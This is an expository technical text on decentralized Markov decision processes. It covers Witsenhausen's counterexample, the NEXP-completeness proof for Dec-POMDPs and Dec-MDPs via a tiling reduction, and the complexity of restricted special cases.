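This leaves agent 1 with an ordinary MDP over its own local states and a reward that changes over time. The backward method solves it and returns a table with one action per local state and time step. Replacing agent 1's policy with this table can't lower the team's return, and agent 2's policy can then be replaced in the same way. If the agents started with an optimal joint policy, they now have an optimal one that ignores history.

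*Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) contains the same theorem and a counterpart for the planner. The planner needs only the current probability distribution over joint states to choose the agents' next decision rules, so it can discard the far longer list of joint histories.

An agent needs to know the time because its forecast of the other agents' states changes from step to step. Suppose agent 2's state runs through 0, 1 and 2 regardless of the agents' actions, and agent 1, whose own state never changes, can press a button at each step. A press earns 1 if agent 2 is in state 2 and loses 1 otherwise. If agent 1 knows the time, it presses only at the third step and earns 1. If it doesn't, it must press with the same probability $p$ at all three steps, for an expected return of $p-2p=-p$, so its best policy is never to press, which earns 0.

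The theorem also depends on the known start state. If a random start put the result of the same coin flip into both agents' states, agent 1's memory of it would be evidence about agent 2. A shared component such as the weather causes the same problem. If agent 2 walked to a shelter because it rained yesterday, agent 1 can use its memory of the rain, but not the current weather, to infer where agent 2 is today. Goldman and Zilberstein leave shared features of this kind out of their analysis.

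History matters again if the observations lose either property. With noisy sensors, an agent must combine many readings to estimate even its own state, as the queue detector showed for a single controller. Observations that depend on the other agent by themselves bring back the coin problem. Suppose agent 2's local state only counts the steps, and its sensor reads agent 1's coin only at step 1. Transitions are independent and the model is still a Dec-MDP, but agent 2 needs its memory to earn more than 1/2. Goldman and Zilberstein only conjecture that agents in these two classes need their full observation sequences, but the examples show that the latest observation isn't enough.

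### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The idea of acting to convey information goes back to control theory. For a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, a single controller with perfect memory can do no better than an affine rule, meaning a linear function of its data plus a constant. Some people conjectured that this held for any arrangement of controllers. Hans Witsenhausen refuted the conjecture with a two-step problem in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968).

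The affine result assumes what Witsenhausen calls the classical information pattern, in which all actions at a given time use the same data and data once available remain available. Agents with separate observations violate the first requirement. A memoryless controller violates the second even when it works alone, because at each step it acts like a separate agent that never received the earlier observations.

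In the counterexample, the initial state $x_0$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the noise $v$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The first controller sees $x_0$ and applies $u_1$. The second sees only $y$ and applies $u_2$:

$$x_1=x_0+u_1,\qquad y=x_1+v,\qquad x_2=x_1-u_2,\qquad \text{cost}=k^2u_1^2+x_2^2 .$$

The first controller knows the state exactly but is penalized for acting, while the second acts without penalty on a noisy reading $y$. If the second controller also knew $x_0$, it could cancel the state exactly and the first could do nothing, for a total penalty of zero. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) gives the second controller's ignorance of $x_0$ as the reason that dynamic programming does not apply. Dynamic programming works backward, so it would have to start with the second controller's best response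 to each $y$, but that response depends on how the first controller maps $x_0$ to $x_1$.

Take $\sigma=1/k$ with $k$ small. Two simple plans each have an expected cost of about 1. In one, the first controller leaves the state alone and the second uses its reading as its estimate of the state, which leaves an error of $v$ with variance 1. In the other, the first controller pushes the state to zero, at an expected cost of $k^2\sigma^2=1$. The best affine pair is only slightly better, with a cost of $1-k^2$.

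Witsenhausen's rule moves the state to $+\sigma$ if $x_0$ is positive and to $-\sigma$ if it is negative. The expected cost of these moves is

$$k^2\,\mathbb{E}\big(|x_0|-\sigma\big)^2=2\Big(1-\sqrt{2/\pi}\Big)\approx 0.404 .$$

The second controller now has to distinguish only two values $2\sigma$ apart under noise of size 1, so its expected error approaches 0 as $\sigma$ grows. The total cost therefore tends to 0.404, compared with 1 for the best affine rules. The sign of $x_0$ has the same role as the coin, and the first controller incurs a cost to make that sign easier for the second to detect.

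Using more than two target values can reduce the cost much further. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, consider $k=0.01$ and $\sigma=500$, where the best linear rules cost close to 1. If the first controller moves the state to the nearest of a row of points about 9.92 apart, the total cost falls to about 0.00089. Nearly all of that comes from the moves, because the second controller picks the wrong point only if the noise exceeds about five standard deviations. Grover et al. also prove that no rule can cost less than about 0.00032, so separate information still hurts the team here however the controllers signal.

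Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists but could not find it. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) determines exactly when linear rules are optimal. They are always optimal for $\sigma\le 1/2$. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal only if $k$ is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. In the standard test case, with $\sigma=5$ and $k=0.2$, the threshold is about 1.98, so $k$ is far below it and the optimal rules are nonlinear.

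Below the threshold, the ratio of $x_1$ to $x_0$ under an optimal first rule does not converge as $x_0$ grows. Lu and Li conclude that no formula with finitely many pieces built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms can be exactly optimal. Simple rules may still perform nearly as well.

In longer chains, each controller in the middle also has to interpret the state it received and, with the same action, shape the state that the next controller will observe. Zhu and Başar (2026) study this problem in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*. They restrict every controller except the last to linear rules, which makes the optimal objective value computable. In a numerical study of three controllers, they still found three separate local minima, and a small change in the variance of the initial state can switch which of them is best.

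## Why the general problem is NEXP-complete

In Witsenhausen's problem, each controller's best rule depends on the other's, and the exact optimum has not been found even though the problem has only two steps. It took two decades to settle how hard such problems are in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1982 that a simple decision problem for two decision makers with separate information is NP-complete, and they later noted that decentralized control of MDPs must therefore be NP-hard. This was only a lower bound, and the general problem turned out to be NEXP-complete, which is much harder.

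### The theorem

Bernstein and colleagues classify the problem of deciding whether a two-agent Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns an expected total reward of at least $K$ over $T$ steps. Each agent's policy maps its own observation history to an action. The input gives the start state, the probabilities and rewards as tables of rational numbers, a horizon $T$ smaller than the number of states, and a rational threshold $K$.

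They prove that this question is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one. It remains NEXP-complete when restricted to Dec-MDPs, where the agents' observations together determine the joint state. The condition $T<|S|$ is needed only for membership in NEXP, since the problem is NEXP-hard even without it.

In the 2000 version of the paper, Bernstein and colleagues proved NEXP-completeness for Dec-POMDPs with two agents, but their proof for Dec-MDPs needed three. The third agent sees the whole state, has only one action and affects nothing, so adding it turns any two-agent Dec-POMDP into a Dec-MDP without changing the problem. For two-agent Dec-MDPs, the same construction proves only PSPACE-hardness, because it starts from a single-agent POMDP. The researchers thought the two-agent case might be easier, but their 2002 proof shows that it is also NEXP-complete, without using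 an agent that sees the whole state.

### Guessing and checking a joint policy

To show that the problem is in NEXP, it is enough to guess a joint policy and check it, with exponential time for both. The size of the guess is easiest to see in Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem that *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. Each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen, and listening gives it a noisy hint of "left" or "right". For horizon $h$, one agent has

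$$|A_i|^{(|\Omega_i|^h-1)/(|\Omega_i|-1)}$$

deterministic policies. The exponent is the number of observation histories at which the agent must act. With 3 actions and 2 observations per agent, the numbers are:

| Horizon | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies | Pairs of histories to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 | 21 |
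| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about $2\times10^{14}$ | 85 |

At horizon 6 there are about $10^{60}$ joint policies. Writing one down is still easy, since it takes 63 entries per agent.

Checking a guessed pair of policies also takes far less computation than searching for one. Once both policies are fixed, no choices remain, so a program can compute the joint probability of each state and each pair of equally long histories, add up the expected rewards, and compare the total with $K$. Because $T<|S|$, there are at most exponentially many pairs of histories, so the check takes exponential time.

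The general problem is hard because each agent's choices affect several joint histories at once, not because there are many policies. In Dec-Tiger, a central controller that hears both agents' hints has 9 joint actions and 4 joint observations, which gives it $9^5=59{,}049$ policies at horizon 2, against 729 for the separate agents. Its problem is still easier, because it can choose a joint action for each joint history independently. A separate agent that has heard "left" must do the same thing whether its partner heard "left" or "right", so its choice affects both joint histories.

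### A board too large to write down

The lower bound requires reducing a NEXP-complete problem to a two-agent Dec-MDP, and Bernstein and colleagues use the tiling problem. Its input is a board size $n$, a set of tile types, and two lists of permitted pairs, $H$ for a tile and the one to its right and $V$ for vertically adjacent tiles. The task is to decide whether tiles of these types can cover the $n\times n$ board with tile-0 at square $(0,0)$ and every pair of neighbours permitted.

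The tiling problem is hard because the input gives $n$ in binary. A board with $2^{100}$ squares on a side takes only about a hundred digits to specify, but it has $2^{200}$ squares. Such a board can record an exponentially long computation. Each row holds the contents of a machine's memory at one step, and the neighbour lists enforce the machine's rules. A consistent tiling then exists exactly when some sequence of guesses leads the machine to accept.

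A history-based policy can encode a tiling. If an agent receives the address of a square one bit at a time and must then name a tile, its policy has to specify a tile for every address. The policy table therefore has $n^2$ relevant entries, while the process that sends the bits has only a small description.

In the 2000 construction, the process gives each agent the address of a random square. Each agent names a tile, and the process penalizes the team if the two answers could not belong to one consistent tiling. Neither agent knows the other's address, so their answers have to be consistent for every pair of addresses that might come up. A small automaton reads the address bits as they are drawn and tracks only whether the squares are equal or adjacent, so the process never stores the addresses.

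This does not give a two-agent Dec-MDP, because the state contains the relation between the squares and neither agent sees it. If both agents saw the relation before answering, they could avoid every penalty even on a board that has no consistent tiling. They could always name the same permitted pair from $H$ for horizontal neighbours, and use other fixed answers for vertical neighbours and equal squares. The 2002 construction therefore has the agents name their tiles first and computes the relation afterwards from addresses that they repeat.

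### The five phases

Bernstein and colleagues illustrate the process on a $4\times4$ board with three tile types. An address has $2\log_2 n=4$ bits, two for the column $x$ and two for the row $y$, with the least significant bit first. The run lasts $4\log_2 n+4=12$ steps.

The select phase takes one step. For each agent, the process draws the position of one address bit and the value that bit will have. In the example, with bits numbered from 0, bit 2 of agent 1's address and bit 1 of agent 2's address will both be 1. The process shows each agent the position and value drawn for the other.

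The generate phase takes five steps. The process draws the remaining bits by coin flips and reveals each agent's address to that agent alone, one bit per step, with a fifth step to move on:

| Bit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Square $(x,y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) |

The state holds only the latest bit of each address, plus the two bits selected at the start. Once the phase is over, the full addresses exist only in the agents' histories.

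The query phase is a single step in which agent 1 names tile-0 and agent 2 names tile-1. The process stores both tiles but shows each agent only its own.

During the four steps of the echo phase, each agent repeats its address bit by bit, and the automaton compares the two addresses. If an agent gets its selected bit wrong, the team loses 1. Adding 1 to a binary number turns its trailing ones into zeros and the next zero into a one, so the automaton can recognize a right-hand neighbour from the pairs of bits as they arrive. Here the pairs are 10, 01, 11 and 00. The first two show that agent 2's column is one more than agent 1's, and the last two show that the rows agree. Both agents see the automaton's state, which is harmless because they have already committed to their tiles.

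The test phase checks the tiles against the rule for the relation the automaton found. If the squares are equal, the tiles must be equal too, and both must be tile-0 if the squares are $(0,0)$. Horizontal neighbours must have a pair of tiles from $H$, and vertical neighbours a pair from $V$. Any other pair of squares can have any tiles. In the example, the squares are horizontal neighbours and tile-1 is allowed to the right of tile-0, so the team gets a total reward of 0.

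All rewards are 0 or −1, and the agents also lose 1 if they do anything but wait while the process is giving out bits. The threshold is $K=0$, so a joint policy reaches it only if no possible run incurs a penalty.

The process keeps only one bit of each address because a state for every pair of addresses would make the Dec-MDP exponentially larger than the tiling problem. On a board of side $2^{100}$ there are $2^{400}$ such pairs, while one bit's position and value take only 400 combinations per agent, or 160,000 for both. Any fixed number of bits would also keep the Dec-MDP small enough, but one is enough as long as the agent does not know which bit is kept.

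Agent 1 cannot find out which of its bits was selected. A Dec-MDP requires that at least one agent observe every part of the state, so the process shows the position of that bit to agent 2. Before the echo phase, agent 2's actions do not affect what agent 1 sees. During the echo phase, both agents can follow the automaton, so agent 2 could in principle signal the position by reciting wrong bits, and the proof has to rule this out.

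### Why only a consistent tiling avoids every penalty

If a consistent tiling exists, the agents can agree on it before the run, name the tile it assigns to their square, and repeat their addresses correctly, so they never incur a penalty. The time needed to find the tiling does not matter, because the problem is only to decide whether a suitable policy exists.

The converse takes three claims about an arbitrary joint policy with an expected total of exactly 0.

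Both agents must repeat their addresses correctly. Suppose they do so up to some bit, and agent 1 then gets the next one wrong. Agent 1's observations so far are compatible with a run in which the process selected that bit, because only agent 2 would have seen the difference. Agent 2 might have named another tile in that run, but agent 1 does not see it. Agent 2 would still have repeated the same address bits, so the automaton would have looked the same. Agent 1 therefore makes the same mistake in that run, and the team loses 1. The run has positive probability, so the expected total is below 0, which is a contradiction. Because the argument covers one bit at a time, it also rules out signalling through wrong bits.

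The agents' tile choices must follow a single tiling, except that the rule for equal squares does not constrain an agent that can tell the two squares differ. In the example, agent 1 can tell, because bit 1 of its own address is 0 and it knows that bit 1 of agent 2's address is 1. Agent 2 knows that bit 2 of agent 1's address is 1, the same as its own bit 2, so as far as it knows, both agents may have the same square. Bernstein and colleagues call a query dangerous to an agent that cannot rule this out.

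Suppose agent 1 faces a dangerous query about some square in one history, and agent 2 faces a dangerous query about the same square in another. The bit that each agent has seen agrees with the shared address, so the two histories can occur together in one run. In that run the automaton reports equal squares, so the agents must have named the same tile. This holds for every such pair of histories, so both agents give the same answer to every dangerous query about a given square, whatever else they have observed. These answers define a tiling $f$.

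Finally, $f$ must be consistent. Horizontal neighbours share every row bit of their addresses, and vertical neighbours share every column bit. The process may have selected a shared bit for both agents, which makes both queries dangerous. For example, the squares $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$ share bits 2 and 3, so if the process selected bit 2 for both agents, both must answer according to $f$. If $f$ placed a forbidden pair of tiles on two neighbouring squares, the test phase of some run would detect it. Similarly, $f$ must assign tile-0 to $(0,0)$, because in some runs both agents receive that square.

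So a joint policy with an expected total of 0 exists exactly when the board has a consistent tiling. The number of states grows only polynomially with the number of digits in $n$ and the number of tile types, and the construction takes polynomial time.

### Agents that see exactly their own local states

The hard instances already involve a team in which each agent sees only its own local state. Bernstein and colleagues do not describe them this way, but their list of variables shows it.

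Both agents see the phase, the bit counter, the automaton's state and a flag for the square $(0,0)$. Agent 1 also sees the position and value of agent 2's selected bit, its own latest address bit and its own tile. Agent 2 sees the corresponding four items. We can define each agent's local state as its private items and its own copy of the shared ones, so that each agent observes exactly its local state, $o_i=s_i$, and the two local states together make up the joint state. Joint states in which the copies disagree never occur, and including them in the tables enlarges the tables only polynomially.

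The transition probabilities also split into one factor per agent, as the factored model requires, because the process draws the two agents' random items separately and everything else follows from the current joint state and action. But each factor depends on both agents. In the generate phase, the bit that agent 1 receives may depend on the selected value, which is part of agent 2's local state. In the echo phase, each agent's copy of the automaton depends on what both agents recite. The reward also depends on both agents, since the test compares two tiles. The problem is therefore NEXP-complete even when each agent knows its own state perfectly, if transitions and rewards can depend on the other agent.

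Allen and Zilberstein prove that a class of Dec-MDPs is NEXP-complete even though each agent knows its local state exactly and the rewards split into a sum.

The argument requires agents with memory. When the query comes, agent 1's local state no longer contains its address, so a memoryless agent would have to name the same tile for nearly every square. If the team may use only memoryless policies, the threshold question is in NP, because a joint policy is then a short table that a program can check in polynomial time.

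### Near-optimal policies

The tiling construction shows little about how hard it is to find a nearly optimal policy, if "nearly" is relative to the size of the rewards. Suppose both agents always name tile-0 and repeat their addresses correctly. They can lose only if the process draws neighbouring squares in the right order, which has probability $2(n-1)/n^3$. This is about 0.09 on the $4\times4$ board and about $10^{-60}$ on a board of side $2^{100}$, so on the larger board this policy is practically optimal whether or not a consistent tiling exists.

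Computing the best expected total to within a fixed absolute tolerance, such as 1/3, is at least as hard as the tiling problem. Every combination of selected bits and addresses has the same probability, $1/(4n^4\log_2^2 n)$, or 1 in 4,096 for the small board. If no consistent tiling exists, at least one combination brings a penalty. Raising the penalty from 1 to $4n^4\log_2^2 n$, which has only a few hundred binary digits even when $n=2^{100}$, therefore makes the best expected total at most −1 if no tiling exists. If a tiling exists, the total is still 0, so an estimate within 1/3 distinguishes the two cases.

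A proof that rules out approximation relative to the size of the rewards needs good and bad cases that differ by a fixed share of the possible reward. Two-prover interactive protocols already had a gap of this kind. In such a protocol, a randomized verifier with limited time questions two provers, who may agree on strategies beforehand but cannot talk once the questioning starts. If the claim being checked is true, some pair of strategies convinces the verifier with high probability. If it is false, every pair fails most of the time. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that the problems these protocols can decide are exactly those in NEXP. The upper bound again comes from guessing the strategies and then checking them.

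The provers correspond to agents, the questions to observations, the replies to actions, and the verifier's acceptance to a reward of 1. The best joint policy then earns close to 1 on yes-instances and much less on no-instances, so a moderately good approximation of the best return would be enough to distinguish them. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003), a two-page conference paper by Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, uses this correspondence to show that some complexity bounds for coordination still hold for approximate solutions. Goldman and Zilberstein cite it as proof that even approximating the optimal solution of a Dec-MDP is as hard as NEXP.

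The correspondence does not directly prove the Dec-MDP result. A verifier may use polynomially many bits of memory, and so have exponentially many possible states. The direct translation therefore covers Dec-POMDPs with compact descriptions. A proof for models that list every state has to work with much less memory, as the tiling construction does by having the agents recite their addresses.

A program can still find a policy that no single agent can improve on its own. Bernstein and colleagues note that the approximation algorithms of the time could guarantee local optimality at best.

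### Infinite horizons

With an infinite horizon, the threshold question becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed this in 1999 for POMDPs under several optimality criteria. A POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, so the result also holds for Dec-POMDPs. Bernstein and colleagues extend it to Dec-MDPs with a construction from their earlier paper, in which adding a second agent that observes the state but cannot influence anything turns any POMDP into a two-agent Dec-MDP.

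Approximation helps here only if the team discounts later rewards. For undiscounted criteria such as the long-run average reward, finding even a near-optimal solution to a POMDP is undecidable, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) recounts in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. With discounting, a program can ignore the distant future. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, everything after step 66 adds less than 0.01 to the return, so an optimal policy for 66 steps is within 0.01 of the best possible return. A near-optimal policy is therefore computable, but computing one this way is impractical. With two possible observations per agent, one agent's policy for 66 steps has about $7\times10^{19}$ entries.

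### Messages between the agents

Although the hardness comes from the agents' separate observations, letting them exchange messages does not change the complexity class, as Seuken and Zilberstein (2005) show in *Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*. They convert a model with messages into an ordinary Dec-POMDP by alternating steps for acting with steps for messaging, which doubles the number of states. Sending a message becomes an action and receiving one becomes an observation. In the other direction, an ordinary Dec-POMDP is a model with an empty set of messages, so the class of models with messages still includes the tiling instances.

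Communication may still help a particular team greatly. If messages are free and instantaneous and the agents share everything they observe, a Dec-MDP becomes an ordinary MDP, which a program can solve in polynomial time. In the tiling process, such a team would not need a tiling. Each agent would learn which of its bits the process had selected, and the two could report false addresses that agree with the selected bits but lie far apart on the board. The test phase accepts any tiles for distant squares, so the agents would never incur a penalty.

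### Worst cases and typical cases

NEXP-completeness describes a problem's hardest instances. The tiling instances have only two agents, noiseless observations and two reward values, and the run lasts 404 steps for a board with $2^{200}$ squares, so the problem can be hard without large teams, poor sensors or long horizons. But these instances are contrived, because an agent has to memorize a random 200-bit string and then look up an answer that may have no pattern. A traffic signal controller does not have to do this if its best action depends mainly on the present queue and the last few minutes of traffic.

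Bernstein and colleagues list distributed control of a power grid and robotic soccer among the problems that fit their model, but a problem can fit the model without being one of its hard instances. Allen and Zilberstein mention empirical evidence that problems in two classes with limited interaction may be easier on average, though they prove that the worst case is still NEXP-complete. A fast exact solver therefore has to exploit a property that the tiling instances lack.

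### What holds without assumptions

Some consequences of NEXP-completeness don't depend on unproved conjectures. Every problem in EXP is also in NEXP and so reduces to the Dec-POMDP problem. The time hierarchy theorem therefore implies that any exact algorithm takes at least $2^{n^{\delta}}$ steps on infinitely many inputs, where $n$ is the input length and $\delta$ is a positive constant. This is a stronger result than the absence of a polynomial-time algorithm.

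There are also teams for which every joint policy that reaches the threshold is either very long to describe or very hard to evaluate. Suppose instead that whenever the threshold could be reached, some joint policy that reached it had a polynomial-size description and a return that could be checked in polynomial time. The problem would then be in NP, and because it is NEXP-complete, so would every problem in NEXP. But the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem implies that NP and NEXP differ.

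The relation to POMDPs depends on a conjecture. A Dec-POMDP can be translated exactly into a single-controller problem, but the result can be exponentially larger. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a polynomial-time translation into a POMDP of polynomial size would imply that PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are equal. Most theorists do not believe these classes are equal, but nobody has ruled it out.

If EXP and NEXP differ, no exact algorithm runs within $2^{n^k}$ steps for any fixed $k$. Writers often claim more. Seuken and Zilberstein, for example, state that under the same assumption exact algorithms need doubly exponential time, which is roughly the time it takes to try every joint policy. The assumption does not imply this, because there are growth rates between exponential and doubly exponential. Bernstein and colleagues wrote in 2000 that the problem would "most likely" take doubly exponential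 time, and the abstract of their 2002 version makes the more careful claim of superexponential time.

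## Easier special cases and how far solvers get

The tiling proof depends on agents memorizing private addresses and then giving matching answers. Some restrictions on the model, the policies or the separation of information rule out such behavior, but others that look just as strict do not. In every row of the table, the input lists all joint states and the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

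| Restriction | Complexity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions, observations and rewards, where the team reward is a sum | P-complete | The problem splits into one MDP per agent |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | NP-complete | Local policies are short tables, but they have to fit together |
| Independent transitions and observations, but agents unsure of their own states | PSPACE-complete | Each agent faces a POMDP and affects the others' choices only through a short list of probabilities |
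| The same, plus a hidden shared component | NEXP-complete | The shared component can deal out tiling addresses |
| Dec-MDP with independent rewards only | NEXP-complete | One agent's state can record the other's actions |
| Event-driven interactions, independent rewards | NEXP-complete | Events can copy one bit at a time between agents |
| The same, with a fixed number of interactions | in NP | Each agent has only a few extra facts to remember |
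| State-dependent actions, independent rewards | NEXP-complete | The available actions reveal the other agent's state |
| Goal-oriented Dec-MDP | NEXP-complete | The goal can stand for a consistent tiling |
| Goal-oriented Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, one goal and equal action costs | P-complete | Each agent takes its own cheapest route |
| Any Dec-POMDP, memoryless deterministic policies | NP-complete | Policies are short tables |
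| Agents that see their own local states and share them one step late | NP-complete | Older history becomes irrelevant |
| Free and immediate sharing | P-complete for Dec-MDPs, PSPACE-complete for Dec-POMDPs | The team acts as one controller |

### Short policies that have to fit together

When the total reward is also a sum of independent rewards, one per agent, the backward method solves each agent's MDP separately. With a joint reward, an agent's best action can depend on what the others plan to do.

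The problem is still in NP, because the agents' policies, which list one action for each local state and time step, are short enough to guess and check in polynomial time. For the lower bound, Goldman and Zilberstein cite the 1982 result of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on team decisions, which holds even if one agent has two actions and the other has three. Graph colouring also shows why the problem is hard. Two agents start in a blank state, and each moves to a random vertex of a graph and names one of three colours. The team loses 1 if the agents are at the same vertex and name different colours, or at neighbouring vertices and name the same colour. They can be sure of avoiding the penalty exactly when the graph can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, and deciding that is NP-complete. This is the same kind of test as the tiling one, but the graph is small enough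 for an agent's local state to identify its vertex.

The joint-reward problem also has a compact algebraic form. Let $x_i(t,s_i,a_i)$ be the probability that agent $i$ is in local state $s_i$ at time $t$ and takes action $a_i$. For two agents, the expected return is

$$\sum_t\;\sum_{s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2} x_1(t,s_1,a_1)\;R\big((s_1,s_2),(a_1,a_2)\big)\;x_2(t,s_2,a_2).$$

Each $x_i$ obeys linear constraints, because the probability of being in a local state has to equal the probability of arriving there. If we hold $x_2$ fixed, the best $x_1$ solves a linear program. When both can vary, the program is bilinear, and a pair that neither agent can improve alone may still be far from the best. *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* (2014) solves such programs by successive approximation. The computation required depends heavily on the number of interactions between the agents, so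 two rovers whose areas share three rocks are much easier to plan for than two that share three hundred. The method also has error bounds that are computed in advance. The earlier coverage-set algorithm of Becker and colleagues gives good solutions before it finishes, but their quality is unknown until then.

If one agent can affect the other's transitions, the guess becomes too long. As in the coin problem, an agent's current state no longer summarizes what it has learned, so its policy may need an entry for every sequence of local states. With 10 local states and a horizon of 50, there can be about $10^{49}$ such sequences. For two agents, checking the policies still takes time polynomial in their length, but they are now exponentially longer than the input.

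### Agents that are unsure of their own states

Suppose transitions and observations are independent, but the agents' observations together do not reveal the joint state, as with two robots that have noisy position sensors. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether this problem is any easier than NEXP. The answer depends on whether the model has a shared component that the agents cannot influence.

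With a shared component, the problem is NEXP-complete. *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues, lists this result without proof, under the name networked distributed POMDPs. The tiling construction of 2000 provides a proof. Because the agents' actions in that construction affect only the reward, the shared component can hold both the address bits and the automaton that compares them. Each agent observes only its own bits. The model then satisfies Becker and colleagues' definitions of transition and observation independence, and some joint policy still avoids every penalty exactly when the board has a consistent tiling.

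Goldman and Zilberstein's own definition has no shared component, and under it the problem is PSPACE-complete. The problem is at least as hard as a POMDP, which is the special case where the second agent has nothing to do. For the upper bound, the return formula above still holds because the agents' histories are still independent. The vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$ have polynomially many entries. For a deterministic policy, each entry is a sum of products of at most $2T$ table entries, so it is a fraction with polynomially many digits. A polynomial-space machine can therefore guess both vectors and compute the return.

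The machine must still check that some local policy produces each guessed vector, if necessary by picking at random among deterministic policies at the start. A vector fails this check if and only if some way of scoring the entries gives it a higher score than every policy's vector. Finding the best policy's score under a given scoring is an ordinary POMDP problem, which takes polynomial memory, and the machine can go through all the scorings it needs one after another, reusing the same memory. So noise in the agents' own sensors raises the complexity from NP to PSPACE, and reaching NEXP requires hidden common causes.

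### Interactions that look small

Allen and Zilberstein proved that the reverse case, in which the rewards are independent but the transitions and observations are not, is NEXP-complete. Their proof changes the tiling process so that one agent's actions affect the other's local state, which lets a purely local reward penalize those actions.

The same trick works when the agents interact only occasionally. In a model with event-driven interactions, an event in one agent's history, such as finishing a task, changes the effect of certain actions of the other. Each agent knows its own local state, and the agents are connected only by these events and by the sum of their rewards. Allen (2009), in *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments*, splits every step of the echo phase into four. Agent 2 repeats its address bit, and an event copies that bit into agent 1's state. Agent 1's bit goes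 into agent 2's state in the same way. If an agent repeats a wrong bit, the *other* agent takes the penalty, which lowers the team's total reward by the same amount. At the end, agent 2 repeats its tile, another event copies it to agent 1, and agent 1's local reward depends on whether the pair is permitted. The run lasts $10\log_2 n+6$ steps, which is 26 for the $4\times4$ board instead of 12. It uses $4\log_2 n$ interactions for the bits and one for each tile type.

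Another model lets the agents interact only through which actions are available. Allen and Zilberstein's example is two people who act separately but share one rowboat for crossing a stream, so if one rows across, the other can't. This model is also NEXP-complete. The process can offer agent 1 only those actions that match agent 2's last bit, so any action agent 1 chooses records that bit in its own state.

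The event-driven problem is easier when agents have few interactions. Allen and Zilberstein state that it is in NP if the number of interactions is at most logarithmic in the number of joint states. Allen's proof adds one yes-or-no flag per interaction to each agent's local state. With $O(\log|S|)$ flags, the state set grows only polynomially, so policies remain short enough to guess.

The flags alone can lose information, however. If agent 1 finds agent 2's task unfinished at step 2 and finished at step 4, it knows more about agent 2's progress than a "finished" flag records, and this may matter for a later interaction. Agents keep the information they need if they record the times as well as the outcomes. Their policies are then polynomially long for any fixed number of interactions, but with logarithmically many they can be somewhat longer than polynomial, about $T^{\log|S|}$ entries,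 so the conclusion is safe only for a fixed number.

In many physical tasks, agents interact constantly. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (2011) gives the example of two robots carrying a chair. Models with independent transitions cannot describe this task, and neither can the transition-decoupled models that Witwicki and Durfee proposed in 2010 to allow limited interaction.

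### Reaching a goal

In a goal-oriented Dec-MDP, every action has a cost, and the team earns a reward only if it is in a goal state at the horizon. Goldman and Zilberstein show that this structure alone does not make the problem easier, because the tiling process can be given a final goal state that the agents reach only if their tiles match.

The problem is P-complete if transitions and observations are also independent, there is a single goal, and all actions have the same cost. For example, two rovers that must both return to a lander can each plan the lowest-cost route there. If there are several possible meeting places, an algorithm can solve two MDPs for each place, one per rover, and pick the best pair. The result is optimal if a rover never benefits from changing its destination on the way, which can be written as a set of inequalities.

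The proof does not account for the risk of missing the deadline. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, and one rover can take a safe route of 6 steps or a shortcut. The shortcut takes 1 step with probability 0.9 but otherwise leaves the rover stuck, incurring the penalty until step 10. The shortcut has the lower expected penalty, 1.9 against 6, but it lowers the chance of a meeting by a tenth. The safe route is better if the reward for meeting, times the partner's chance of arriving, exceeds 41. The rovers' choices then depend on each other. The result holds when the route with the lowest expected penalty is also the most likely to get the rover there in time.

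### Policies without memory

A designer who cannot change the model can still make the problem easier by restricting the policies. Memoryless deterministic policies are short tables, so the threshold question for them is in NP in the size of the joint model. This holds even with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards, because a memoryless policy's return is the solution of a set of linear equations. With unlimited memory, the infinite-horizon discounted question is undecidable.

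Finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard. The colouring problem shows this for teams, since its agents make only one decision and have nothing to remember. Littman proved it in 1994 for a single controller with imperfect sensors. To see why, suppose a process picks a clause of a logical formula at random and shows the controller the clause's variables one at a time. The controller answers "true" or "false" to each, and earns 1 once an answer makes the clause true. A memoryless controller must give the same answer whenever it sees the same variable, so its policy is an assignment of truth values. It is certain to earn 1 exactly when that assignment satisfies the formula. *Integer programming for weakly coupled stochastic dynamic programs with partial information* (2020) applies integer programming to problems of this kind, where one controller runs many separate POMDPs linked only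 by limits on the joint action.

Randomness can partly replace memory. If a robot sees the same blank wall on both sides of a door and always turns right, it will never find the door from one side. If it turns at random, it will eventually find the door from either side. Finding the best randomized policy is also a bilinear program, because the unknown frequency of each state multiplies the unknown probability of each action. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) proves that this problem is NP-hard even for a "blind" controller, which ignores its observations.

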